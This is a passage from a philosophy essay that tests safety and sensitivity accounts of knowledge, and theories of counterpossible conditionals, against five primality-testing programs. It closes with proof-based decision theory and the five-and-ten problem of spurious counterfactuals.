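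Pritchard's repair also requires specifying which other beliefs count. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao tests the proposals in the literature on one case of knowledge and one of lucky belief, and argues that none gives the right answer. The test programs show how much this choice matters. TABLE is never wrong up to a million, but it returns 0 for 1,000,003, which is prime. FERMAT wrongly returns 1 for 113201, which is only 126 less than 113327. It makes this mistake because 113201 is 11 × 41 × 251, 2¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by each factor, and 113200 is a multiple of 100.

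Whether FERMAT's correct belief about 113327 is safe may depend on which safety condition we use. Sosa's and Timothy Williamson's conditions allow no false belief in any close world, so the belief is unsafe if FERMAT could easily have run on 113201 instead. Pritchard's condition tolerates a few mistakes in the less close worlds, so it might count the belief as safe. None of these conditions gives a reason to measure closeness by the distance between two inputs, and the rarity of FERMAT's mistakes seems to matter more. But using that rarity replaces the question about 113327 with one about how often the program errs.

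*Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin, 2018) describes a case in which being right in every nearby world does not settle whether someone has knowledge. A machine examines people's DNA and reports who their parents are. It is accurate for everyone except Joe, because it tells him that his parents are cousins without checking. They are cousins, and on the common view that nobody could have had different biological parents, this is a necessary truth. Joe gets the same report in every nearby world, so his belief is safe. Collin adds that if operating the machine takes skill, Joe is right because of his competence. That is enough for knowledge on another of Sosa's theories, but Joe still seems merely lucky.

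The matching program returns 1 immediately if its input is 113327 and otherwise runs TRIAL. It is correct on every number, but it does no more work on 113327 than CONSTANT does.

Gaultier's *Knowledge, Modal Robustness, and Mathematical Platonism* (2025) argues that safety and sensitivity together are not enough to exclude luck from beliefs in necessary truths, and that a further condition is needed that is not about what would or could have happened. Troy Cross had already moved in a similar direction. Blome-Tillmann reports that Cross gave up on sensitivity in favour of a principle about explanation. Such a principle suits the test programs, since TRIAL's output seems to have something to do with 113327's lack of factors, while CONSTANT's does not. But both outputs follow from the programs' code and the rules of arithmetic. An explanatory theory must explain why only TRIAL's derivation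 involves the number's being prime, without appealing to what would have happened otherwise.

### Possibilities for someone who has not done the sum

Collin keeps the conditions about possibility but changes the kind of possibility they use. Philosophers of knowledge usually consider ways the world could have been. Collin prefers ways the world might be, for all a particular person has worked out. Nobody's parents could have been different people, but someone may still be unsure who their parents are. Similarly, 56 × 83 = 4642 is impossible, but it is a live possibility for a person who has not yet multiplied the numbers. (The product is 4648.)

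Collin describes these possibilities as *scenarios*, which are complete descriptions written in an idealised language. He says a scenario is open to a person if that person has not in fact ruled it out *a priori*, that is, by reasoning without observation. This rule is meant to avoid the problems with three others. Counting every scenario as open would include some the person has already excluded. Counting only those that fit what the person knows would make a definition of knowledge circular. Excluding whatever an ideal reasoner could refute by thought alone would exclude all false arithmetic and bring back the necessity problem.

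A belief is then sensitive if, in the closest open scenarios where it is false, the person does not hold it by the same method. Collin applies this to Mathema, who gets 12 × 13 = 156 from a broken calculator that generates answers at random. In the closest scenario where the product is a different number, Mathema still sees 156 on the display and believes it. A working calculator would show the different number, because it shows a number only when that number is the product.

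To judge whether a belief is safe, Collin measures closeness from a partial description that records only how the person formed the belief. Contradicting this description makes a scenario more distant, but adding facts to it does not. The description of CONSTANT's run includes nothing about factors, so scenarios where 113327 is composite are as close as those where it is prime, and CONSTANT's belief is unsafe. TRIAL's run includes 335 divisions with remainders. Any scenario where 113327 has a factor between 2 and 336 contradicts one of them, so it is more distant. Whether TABLE's belief is safe depends on whether the description covers how the list was made. Collin does accept testimony if every link in the chain, including the first, tracks the facts.

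This repair comes closer to the intended verdicts than the others because it depends on what the program did. But the remainder that FERMAT computes is consistent with 113327 being either prime or composite, so without some way to weigh scenarios, FERMAT still gets the same verdict as CONSTANT.

TRIAL's verdict also has a gap. A scenario in which 113327 is composite but no number from 2 to 336 divides it would contradict none of TRIAL's remainders. To exclude this scenario, we have to say that TRIAL has ruled it out a priori, and Collin does not define what ruling something out a priori requires. He expects a full theory to have two stages, the first explaining knowledge from experience in terms of what a person has ruled out a priori, and the second explaining ruling out. For a program that only does arithmetic, the second stage is the whole problem. Collin replies to the charge of circularity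 that even a circular condition can reveal something about the structure of knowledge. That may be so, but we can't use a circular condition to determine which of five programs has ruled something out.

Melchior takes another route and lets the sensitivity condition range over impossible worlds, where the arithmetic itself differs.

### Objections from ordinary cases

Even if someone found the right account of such conditionals, and it implied that TRIAL would have returned 0 and CONSTANT would have returned 1, sensitivity would still face objections unrelated to mathematics.

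Jonathan Vogel and Sosa argue that the tracking condition excludes too much ordinary knowledge. In a standard example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and concludes that it is now in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so he seems to know this. But if the bag were not in the basement, it would probably have snagged on the way down, and Ernie would still believe it was there. Similarly, if the least disruptive change that makes 113327 composite makes it one of the rare composites that pass the test, FERMAT would still have returned 1. Christiano's "probably" helps here, since it lets FERMAT get most of the credit for knowing, but it relies on a probability that nobody has yet defined.

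Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, argues that the trouble with Ernie depends on where the method appears in the condition. Nozick puts it in the supposition: if p were false *and S used M*, S would not believe p. This is the version that excludes Ernie. Other philosophers suppose only that p is false, and ask whether S would then believe p *by M*. Zhao objects that this lets in lucky beliefs. For example, Nozick's grandmother could have such poor eyesight that she can hardly tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, her family would still reassure her, so she would believe he was well by testimony, not by sight. Her actual belief, which she formed by sight, therefore meets the condition despite her poor eyesight.

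Christiano's test avoids this second problem because it keeps the program and the number fixed. Without that restriction, CONSTANT's answer could count as sensitive merely because of how its operator chose the number. For example, an operator might run CONSTANT only on numbers that TRIAL has already passed. If 113327 had been composite, she would not have run CONSTANT on it, so its answer would count as sensitive. The operator knows that the number is prime, but CONSTANT has contributed nothing to that knowledge.

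Sensitivity also conflicts with *closure*, the widely accepted principle that someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. I know that I have hands, and I know this implies that I am not a handless brain in a vat. But on Nozick's theory I don't know that I am not such a brain, because if I were one, I would still believe that I wasn't. Nozick accepted this result and used it in his answer to scepticism.

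FERMAT gives a mathematical version. Suppose that if 113327 were composite, it would be a typical composite, which FERMAT would catch. Then FERMAT knows that 113327 is prime. Its being prime implies that it is not a composite that passes FERMAT's test. But FERMAT does not know this consequence, because it would still return 1 if the number were such a composite.

Saul Kripke found failures that are harder to accept, because they involve no far-fetched scenario. In his best-known example, a driver passes a real red barn in a county full of fake barns, none of which can be red. If there had been no red barn there, the driver would not have believed there was one. If there had been no real barn there, there might have been a fake one of another colour, which the driver would have taken for a barn. On Nozick's theory, the driver can therefore know that there is a red barn without knowing that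 there is a barn.

Defenders of sensitivity have answered both complaints. Wallace's *A Defence of the Sensitivity Analysis of Knowledge* argues that sensitivity handles Sosa's counterexamples better than his own safety condition does. Fred Adams and Murray Clarke defended Nozick's theory against Kripke in 2005. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017) offers a tracking theory that keeps closure and aims to cover methods and necessary truths.

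Another way to restore closure is to count a belief as tracking the truth if it rests on a sensitive belief that implies it. Blome-Tillmann discusses this as a version of an idea of Sherrilyn Roush's. The proposal works badly for mathematics because, if implication is defined by possible worlds, every statement implies every necessary truth. "Someone has given me a number" implies that 113327 is prime, because 113327 is prime in every possible world where someone has given me a number. A program that reliably detected whether it had received an input, and returned 1 on that basis, would meet the condition.

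Safety and sensitivity also both depend on how the method is described, and a program's code does not settle this. The program that treats 113327 as a special case and otherwise runs TRIAL has two natural descriptions. If its method is the whole program, it never makes a mistake. If its method is only the part that ran on 113327, it is "return 1", which is CONSTANT. The second description gives the verdict that most people would want, but applying it everywhere would wrongly count against TRIAL. What TRIAL knows about 113327 seems to depend on its instruction to return 0, which did not run on that input.

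## Worlds in which mathematics is different

Unlike Collin's scenarios, which depend on what a particular person has worked out, impossible worlds don't depend on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives the familiar definition, that they are ways things could not have been, and another, that they are worlds where the laws of logic fail. By the second definition, which worlds count as impossible depends on what the laws of logic are. A world in which 113327 is composite is impossible by the first definition, but it is less clear whether it breaks a law of logic or only a law of arithmetic.

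Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, uses such worlds to give a semantics for counterpossibles. As Melchior presents it, "if p were so, q would be so" is true if q holds in the nearest worlds, *possible or impossible*, where p holds, whereas the standard account considers only possible worlds. One of Nolan's examples is about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass. This is impossible. Even so, it seems true that if Hobbes had done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. Hobbes had no connection with these children, so a world where he squares the circle and they don't care is more like ours than one where he squares it and they do. The worlds least like ours are what Nolan calls exploding worlds, in which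 every statement is true.

Nolan also considers the *strangeness of impossibility condition*, under which any possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible world. Berto and colleagues rely on the same condition to leave ordinary counterfactuals unchanged.

Nolan offers the condition only as a conjecture and discusses apparent exceptions. For example, someone in awe of Kurt Gödel might say that if Gödel had believed Fermat's Last Theorem to be false, it would have been false. Gödel could have believed that, so under the condition we judge the remark by possible worlds. The theorem is true in all of them, so the remark is false, but Nolan thinks it might be true in some conversations.

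### Three pocket calculators

Melchior uses this account to stop sensitivity from being trivial for mathematical beliefs. His example is again someone who multiplies 13 by 14 on a pocket calculator and believes the answer it shows, 182. The belief is sensitive if, in the nearest impossible worlds where 13 × 14 is not 182 and the person uses the same calculator, they don't believe that it is 182.

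The first calculator is perfectly reliable. Melchior holds that worlds where the product is different and the calculator is still reliable are nearer than worlds where the calculator is defective. In the nearest worlds where the product is different, the calculator therefore shows some other number, so the belief is sensitive. The second calculator displays numbers at random, so it still shows 182 in some of the nearest worlds. The third is the earlier example of a calculator that always shows 182. Among worlds with different arithmetic, those where the device is the same are nearer than those where it is built differently, so it would still have shown 182. Beliefs based on the second and third calculators are therefore insensitive, which is the correct result.

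Safety needs more than this. People could easily have used any of the three calculators, and under the strangeness condition the nearby worlds where they do are all possible ones. Even the calculator that always shows 182 therefore gives safe beliefs. Melchior concludes that a defender of safety has to drop the condition and count some impossible worlds as close.

It is hard to say how close impossible worlds are to the actual world. Safety theorists such as Sosa and Pritchard want the belief that one is not a brain in a vat to be safe, so they treat worlds where one is a brain in a vat as distant. For false arithmetic to affect safety, some worlds where it holds must be closer than those vat worlds. Melchior finds this plausible for worlds that differ only in a technical detail of logic, but leaves open which impossible worlds can be close and whether the most basic laws of logic can fail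 in them.

Allowing impossible worlds also causes problems for ordinary counterfactuals. If someone had run TRIAL ten minutes later, 113327 would still have been prime. But this is no longer guaranteed if a world with different arithmetic can be among the nearest worlds in which TRIAL runs late. Christiano's test is a version of sensitivity, so it can keep the strangeness condition and avoid this problem, but it still requires an ordering of the impossible worlds.

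### Two worlds for TRIAL

Melchior's verdict on the reliable calculator depends on what he holds fixed. He says in a note that he keeps its reliability and lets its display change. For the calculator that always shows 182, he keeps its construction. Both choices seem natural, but the reliable calculator has a construction too, and in the actual world the same circuits and key presses produce 182.

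TRIAL illustrates the choice. Dividing 113,327 by 7 on paper takes five small steps, the last of which subtracts 63 from 67 and leaves a remainder of 4. We can imagine two worlds in which 7 × 16,189 is 113,327 instead of 113,323.

In the first world, the last step leaves a remainder of 0. TRIAL has already tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 without success, so it returns 0 after its sixth division and skips the other 329.

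In the second world, TRIAL runs exactly as it does in ours. It subtracts 63 from 67, gets 4, moves on to 8, finds no exact divisor up to 336, and returns 1. The number 113,327 is a multiple of 7 there, but dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder.

The first world keeps the general principle that multiples of 7 leave no remainder on division by 7, so someone could argue that it is nearer. But it also requires 67 − 63 to be 0. If that is true everywhere in that world, many other sums change too. If it is true only during this run, the same subtraction has different answers in different places. In the second world, every small sum and TRIAL's entire run, including its output, stay the same, but the run is no longer linked to the number.

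In 1979, David Lewis published a ranking for ordinary counterfactuals that puts avoiding large violations of physical law first and matching particular facts second. The ranking gives no answer here, because both worlds violate arithmetic and it has no rule for deciding whether a false subtraction is a bigger violation than a multiple of 7 that leaves a remainder when divided by 7.

If we follow Melchior and hold reliability fixed, we would favour the first world, since a reliable primality test returns 0 on a composite number. But this rule cannot distinguish the programs we most need to tell apart. For example, the program described earlier that returns 1 immediately on 113327 and otherwise runs TRIAL is never wrong, so it is exactly as reliable as TRIAL.

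| Program | Output if its reliability is held fixed | Output if its actual run is held fixed | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAL | 0 | 1 | Knows |
| TABLE, up to a million | 0 | 1 | Disputed |
| FERMAT | Probably 0 | 1 | Very probably knows |
| Returns 1 on 113327, otherwise runs TRIAL | 0 | 1 | Does not know |
| CONSTANT | It has no reliability to hold fixed | 1 | Does not know |

Under either rule, TRIAL and the program with the special case get the same result. To get the intended verdicts, we would have to hold reliability fixed for one and the actual run fixed for the other. Our only reason for doing so would be that we already think one knows and the other doesn't.

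The two programs differ in what we need to prove them correct. We can prove that TRIAL is right about every number without using the fact that 113327 is prime, but the proof for the other program has to use it. An ordering of worlds by what is true in them does not reflect this difference, because the statement "this program returns 0 exactly when its input is composite" is true of both programs in our world.

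### No complete world is only subtly wrong

Perhaps worlds could be ordered by how hard their errors are to find. Someone who hasn't done the divisions can take seriously a world where 113327 is composite, but not one where 2 + 2 = 5. We might therefore admit only worlds whose errors are hard to find, and use them to represent what a bounded reasoner has not yet ruled out.

Jens Christian Bjerring proved in 2013 that this cannot work if the worlds are complete, meaning that each contains, for every statement, either that statement or its negation. He was trying to model reasoners who miss complicated consequences but always make the simple inferences. Such a reasoner would rule out blatantly impossible worlds and leave subtly impossible ones open, but Bjerring showed that every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible.

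A complete world contains, for every statement, either that statement or its negation. Suppose such a world contains statements from which a contradiction follows, but only by a long proof. Each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by one simple inference. If the world contains every line, it contains the contradiction at the end. If it doesn't, it contains the negation of some first missing line, which breaks a simple inference in a way a competent reasoner would notice. Either way, the world contains a blatant error. A framework of complete worlds can therefore represent reasoners who see every consequence or reasoners who miss even the simplest ones, but nobody in between.

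The altered seven times table is a small example of the same thing. A complete world has to contain the step that adds a number other than 7, and anyone who looked at that step would see the error. Both worlds described for TRIAL are blatantly impossible in this sense, so the ordering can't rank one above the other for having a less obvious error.

One response is to allow incomplete worlds, which leave some statements undecided. A partial description in which 113327 is composite could then omit the step that goes wrong. But it could equally omit what TRIAL returns, which would leave the conditional undecided. Bjerring and Wolfgang Schwarz later argued that many impossible-worlds accounts cannot be the modest extensions of the standard account that their defenders intend. Melchior mentions this objection but does not address it.

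### Measuring distance in bits

*Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2022) proposes replacing the intuitive notion of similarity between worlds with a number. It responds to critics of Lewis such as Michael Morreau, who complained that nobody knows how to combine similarities and differences into an overall score.

Their worlds are finite strings of 0s and 1s, each recording the state of a speaker's surroundings. The algorithmic complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string that repeats "10" a million times has low complexity, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. The distance between two world-states is then:

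S(x, y) = max{K(x | y), K(y | x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

It is close to 0 if a short program turns each string into the other, and close to 1 if neither is any help in producing the other. A second quantity compares the simplest laws that could have produced each string, so that a world exactly like ours except that I am a wizard does not count as near. (Corrêa and de Oliveira write this quantity as a ratio and say that it is about 0 when the laws are the same. A ratio of two equal numbers is 1, so the formula seems to need a logarithm or some other repair.)

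The proposal gives sensible results for chance events. In their example, a lottery draws 71, 43, 66, 87 and 100, and Ana holds a ticket with the first four of these numbers and 99. They argue that the world where she wins is no closer to the actual world than any other world with a different last number, because a random draw can't be compressed. They acknowledge that no program can compute K for every string and that the method covers only worlds that a computer could generate.

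The second limit is fatal for TRIAL. Corrêa and de Oliveira treat the surroundings as the output of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and ordinary mathematics determines what a Turing machine does. A machine can print "7 × 16,189 = 113,327", but its output then records a false equation in a world with normal arithmetic, like a misprint in a textbook. Nothing in the string makes it a record of a world where the equation is true.

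Even if we ignore this and write down records of the two worlds, both are almost the same distance from the record of TRIAL's actual run. A program can turn the actual record into a record of the first world with an instruction to change one remainder to 0 and carry on from there. It needs no further instructions to leave out the 329 missing divisions, because their absence follows from the change. To produce the second world, it needs an instruction to change one entry in a multiplication table. Both instructions are short, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. Algorithmic complexity is only defined relative to a reference machine, and switching machines can change it by more than the difference between two short instructions.

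Corrêa and de Oliveira also convert distances into probabilities, which could help interpret Christiano's "probably". They give each world the weight e⁻ˢ and rescale the weights to add up to 1. But since S lies between 0 and about 1, even the most distant world gets more than a third of the nearest world's weight. If there are many more distant worlds than near ones, as one would expect, the distant ones will largely determine the probability.

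### Impossible, but still logical

*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) divides the worlds into kinds instead of measuring distance, and assigns each supposition to the mildest kind that can accommodate it.

The *normal* worlds, N, obey classical logic. They include the metaphysically possible worlds and also some impossible ones, such as worlds where gold has atomic number 50 instead of 79. On the usual view, gold could not have had a different atomic number, but someone who supposes that it had will still reason in the ordinary way. The *anti-logical* worlds, I, need not obey any logic. The truth value of "A and B" at these worlds is stipulated separately instead of depending on those of A and B, as it does at normal worlds, so "A and B" can be true when A is false.

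A *selection function* f takes a world w and a supposition φ, and picks out the set of worlds f(w, φ) at which to evaluate consequences. "If φ were so, ψ would be so" is true at w if ψ is true at every world in that set. Three constraints apply in the basic system, SCP:

- φ is true at every selected world.
- If φ is metaphysically possible, every selected world is metaphysically possible.
- If φ is logically possible, every selected world is normal.

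SCP still allows f to select no worlds for an impossible supposition. Every conditional with that supposition would then be true, as in vacuism. The extended system, SCP1, therefore adds the *non-empty constraint*, which requires f(w, φ) to contain at least one world. It also treats all normal worlds as logically possible relative to one another. Huang and Wen prove that both systems are sound, complete and decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine which formulas are valid in them.

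It is unclear from Huang and Wen's examples whether "113327 is composite" belongs to a normal world or an anti-logical one. They place "Water is XYZ", where XYZ is some substance other than H₂O, in a normal world. They place "Hobbes squared the circle" in an anti-logical world because they class it as a logical impossibility. But no purely logical rule refutes Hobbes. He was refuted in 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. If a falsehood of geometry is anti-logical, a falsehood of arithmetic presumably is too. But the language of SCP has no numbers, so it can only represent "113327 is composite" by a single letter. A single letter does not contradict itself, so by the definition of a normal world, it can be true in one.

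If it goes to a normal world, SCP1 guarantees that at least one world is selected, and at a normal world a sentence and its negation are never both true. So "had 113327 been composite, TRIAL would have returned 0" and "had 113327 been composite, TRIAL would not have returned 0" cannot both be true. But nothing determines which of them is true, and neither is if f selects some worlds where TRIAL returns 0 and others where it doesn't.

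The logic can give the right result for CONSTANT if we add an assumption. In SCP1, whatever is logically necessary stays true under any logically possible supposition. If we count "CONSTANT returns 1" as logically necessary, on the grounds that it takes no arithmetic to see it, then CONSTANT would still have returned 1, and it fails Christiano's test as it should. TRIAL would fail too if we counted "TRIAL returns 1" as logically necessary, so we have to treat its output as a fact of arithmetic, which the supposition may change. This is a reasonable way to describe the difference between the two programs, but we supplied the classification ourselves rather than deriving it from the logic.

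If the supposition goes to an anti-logical world, the logic determines almost nothing. TRIAL can return 0 in the selected worlds of one model, 1 in those of another, and both in those of a third, and all three models satisfy every constraint. The same is true of CONSTANT. Huang and Wen write that SCP1 can "robustly" make it false that Hobbes's success would have cured sick children, since there is no substantive connection between the two. That seems too strong, because the non-empty constraint only prevents the conditional from being automatically true. Whether it is false depends on what a modeller stipulates about the selected worlds.

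### Where mathematics supplies the ordering

In the theory of relative computability, counterpossibles get definite truth values from an ordering that philosophers did not have to invent. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) takes its examples from this theory, which studies what an algorithm could solve if it had the answers to some other problem.

A set of whole numbers is *decidable* if some algorithm correctly answers, for any number and in finite time, whether the number is in the set. Many problems can be coded as sets of numbers, and Jenny uses three that are undecidable. The validity problem asks which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid, the halting problem asks which programs eventually stop, and arithmetical truth asks which sentences of arithmetic are true. No algorithm solves any of the three, and Jenny argues that this could not have been otherwise. Nevertheless,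 he holds that the first of these statements is true and the second false:

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would also be decidable.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would also be decidable.

The reason involves what Alan Turing called oracle machines, which are ordinary Turing machines that can also look up the answer to any question about one chosen problem. A machine with an oracle for validity can decide which programs halt, but not which arithmetical statements are true. A set A is *Turing reducible* to a set B if a machine with an oracle for B can decide A. Sets that are reducible to each other have the same *Turing degree*, and one degree is below another if its sets are reducible to the other's but not the reverse. The lowest degree consists of the sets that are actually decidable.

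Jenny represents each world by an *ideal*, a non-empty collection of these degrees that contains everything below any of its members and, for any two members, the degree of their combined information. A set is decidable at a world if its degree is in that world's ideal. If each world were a single degree instead, no world would make exactly the sets definable in the language of arithmetic decidable, because no single degree sits just above all of theirs. One world is nearer to ours than another if the first ideal is contained in the second, so moving away from the actual world always means making more problems decidable.

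Both verdicts follow, because the nearest world where validity is decidable is the ideal containing the degree of the validity problem and everything below it. The halting problem is decidable there because it has the same degree as validity, but arithmetical truth is not, because its degree is much higher. The ordering is only partial, since Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proved in 1954 that there are sets A and B neither of which is reducible to the other. For such a pair, "if A or B were decidable, B would be decidable" and "if A or B were decidable, B would not be decidable" are both false. Jenny keeps vacuism for outright contradictions, since no ideal makes a statement and its negation true together.

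### Do computability theorists need false counterpossibles?

Jenny intends this as an objection to vacuism in general. Textbooks introduce reducibility with counterfactuals. Martin Davis, for instance, asks what else we could solve if we could solve a given problem. If every counterpossible were true, reducibility understood this way would hold between any two undecidable sets, and the theory would have no subject matter. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to abolish an established branch of mathematics.

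He considers several ways of explaining the counterfactuals away. One replaces them with claims about hypercomputers, imaginary machines that perform infinitely many steps in a finite time, perhaps by taking one minute over the first step, half a minute over the second, and so on. This gives wrong results for some pairs of undecidable sets where neither set is reducible to the other. An ordinary machine could list the members of each set if it ran forever, and a hypercomputer could finish both lists. Laws of nature that allowed a machine that decides one set would therefore presumably allow a machine that decides the other.

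Another replacement, which is harder to dismiss, is that some algorithm would decide the halting problem if given complete information about validity. This supposition is possible because we could be given the information without having an algorithm that produces it. Jenny accepts that this replacement gives the right results, but his reply is about the order of explanation. In his standard 1967 textbook, Hartley Rogers first explains reducibility by a counterfactual and then uses that understanding to judge formal definitions. He rejects truth-table reducibility as too narrow because it misses cases that are intuitively reductions.

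In *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Dohrn answers that Rogers needs only the intuition that some counterpossibles are true and others false. We accept "if A, then C" when we have an argument from A to C that doesn't consider whether A is possible. We reject it when we have such an argument from A to not-C and none from A to C. These intuitions correctly separate reductions from non-reductions even if every counterpossible is true, much as everyday physics predicts well without being correct. Dohrn takes no side on vacuism. He also repeats a complaint by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne that none of Jenny's denied counterpossibles come from mathematicians' writings.

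Dohrn's objection seems right about the general debate, but it doesn't damage Jenny's semantics, which orders the worlds correctly whatever computability theorists are committed to. Dohrn's rule also gives a promising result for TRIAL. An argument leads from "113327 is composite" to "TRIAL returns 0", while the rival argument is arguably not allowed, because it uses all 335 remainders, which together amount to a proof that the supposition is impossible. But Dohrn requires the other premises to hold "independently of whether the antecedent is true or not". When the antecedent is a false statement of arithmetic, deciding which arithmetical facts are independent of it is most of the original problem.

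### Why the Turing degrees cannot help with primality

Jenny's ordering works because reducibility already has an exact definition. But every ideal includes the bottom degree, so every set that is actually decidable, such as the set of primes, is decidable at all of his worlds. He therefore has no world where primality is undecidable, and every counterfactual that begins "If primality were undecidable" is vacuously true.

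Christiano's supposition does not help either, because it leaves the Turing degree of the set of primes unchanged. If 113327 were composite and every other number stayed as it is, the set would lose one member but remain decidable, since a program could check for 113327 and then run TRIAL. More generally, two sets that differ in only finitely many members always have the same Turing degree. Turing degree also fails to distinguish the programs by their outputs. All five stop on every input, so the set of numbers on which each returns 1 is decidable, and the sets for TRIAL and CONSTANT both have the lowest Turing degree.

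Jenny suggests extending his model to cover facts other than decidability by grouping full worlds by which sets are decidable in them, then ordering the worlds within each group. Two worlds with the same decidable sets would be in the same group even if 113327 has a factor in only one of them. The Turing degrees order the groups but don't determine the order within each group.

A finer measure of difficulty does not help. Complexity theorists also compare problems by whether an algorithm can convert answers to one into answers to another in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed in 2002 that an algorithm can test for primality within such a limit, so primality is at the bottom of that ordering as well. More fundamentally, measures of this kind compare problems with infinitely many instances, while Christiano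 asks about a single number. The fastest algorithm for "is 113327 prime?" is CONSTANT, which returns 1 without doing any test.

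## Counterfactuals built from proofs

Proof lengths, unlike Turing degrees, apply to single numbers. A bounded reasoner could treat a false statement as implying whatever it can prove from that statement before it finds the contradiction. According to Williamson, a similar race produces our intuitions about counterpossibles. But a theorist can fix a proof system and measure lengths in it, so the outcome no longer depends on what a particular person has already worked out.

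### Choosing an action by searching for proofs

Counterfactuals built from proofs come from decision theory. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask what the best action is for a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. Any action the program doesn't take is logically impossible, but they note that people seem able to reason about impossible suppositions. For example, we can describe how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. That description would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ.

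Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent holds its opponent's action fixed, defecting always pays 1 more. But the opponent runs the same code, so the two actions cannot differ, and Soares and Fallenstein want a counterfactual in which both change together. One of their attempts draws the links between algorithms as a graph. The other is a form of updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and it works by searching for proofs:

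```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → E() = o":
            return a
return the first action on the list
```

A() is the agent's action, E() is the outcome, and PA is Peano arithmetic. The arrow is the ordinary "if" of logic, so an implication is true whenever its first part is false. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent first searches for a proof that either action leads to the outcome 3 and finds none. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2 and returns "cooperate". The programmer doesn't need to mark where the agent's copy sits in the environment, because any proof about the outcome must already cover the copy's behavior.

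No real machine could run this, since it needs an oracle to determine which sentences PA proves. Soares and Fallenstein accept that because they want to define the best action, not provide a practical method. They worry more about using the algorithm to judge other programs. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. PA proves that A() is not Med, so it also proves "A() = Med → E() = 3". If the search tries Med before High, it returns Med as the best action. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a longer paper on the same subject, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

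The algorithm does better when it evaluates its own actions. If PA proved that the algorithm doesn't take some action a, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. Since the search tries the best outcome first, the algorithm would return either a or another action for which PA proves the same thing. If PA proves only truths, the algorithm can't return a, so it returns another such action and really gets the best outcome. If PA refutes none of the algorithm's options, the search finds only genuine implications. This safeguard exists because the algorithm acts on the proofs, which TRIAL and the rock don't do.

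### How an agent can prove that it should take five dollars

A slightly different agent has no such protection. *Embedded Agency* describes one in its account of the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its agent and world amount to this:

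```
def U():
    return A()

def A():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x is greater than y
    if the search succeeds: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

U() is the world, which pays the agent whatever amount it takes. x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The programs can refer to their own and each other's code by a standard programming trick. If the search runs long enough, the agent takes the five dollars, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten, since ten is more.

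The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "PA proves P", Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. This is surprising because □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it, yet PA can prove this only when it can also prove P itself.

Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's search succeeds, because P has the required form and 5 is greater than 0. So A() = 5.
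3. U() returns whatever A() returns, so U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, "A() = 10" is false, so any implication that starts with it is true. The second half of P is also true.
5. P is therefore true if PA proves it. The argument so far uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out, and PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent's search succeeds, and it takes the five dollars.

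The second half of P is a *spurious counterfactual*. PA can prove it only because the agent does not take the ten dollars, and the agent does not take them because PA can prove it. The proof contains no mistake, so the agent can't avoid this by thinking for longer.

Step 2 assumes that the agent finds any proof that exists. If the agent's search is limited, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch (2016) provides in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The agent might also get the proof from someone else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes a malicious proof searcher that gives the agent a spurious but valid proof.

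TRIAL never searches for proofs about itself, so it doesn't have this problem. But spurious implications about the test programs arise even without Löb's theorem, because PA disproves "113327 is composite" by ordinary arithmetic and therefore proves every implication with that statement as its premise.

### Repairs and their costs

The example may seem rigged, because the agent above takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for proofs about both actions, shortest first, and take the action with the better result. It would take the ten, since U's code immediately gives "A() = 10 → U() = 10". But *Embedded Agency* points out that this depends on the world being easy to predict. If we rewrite U so that it returns the same payoffs but is harder to analyse, the legitimate proof becomes longer, while the spurious one hardly changes because it bypasses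 the complicated part of the world.

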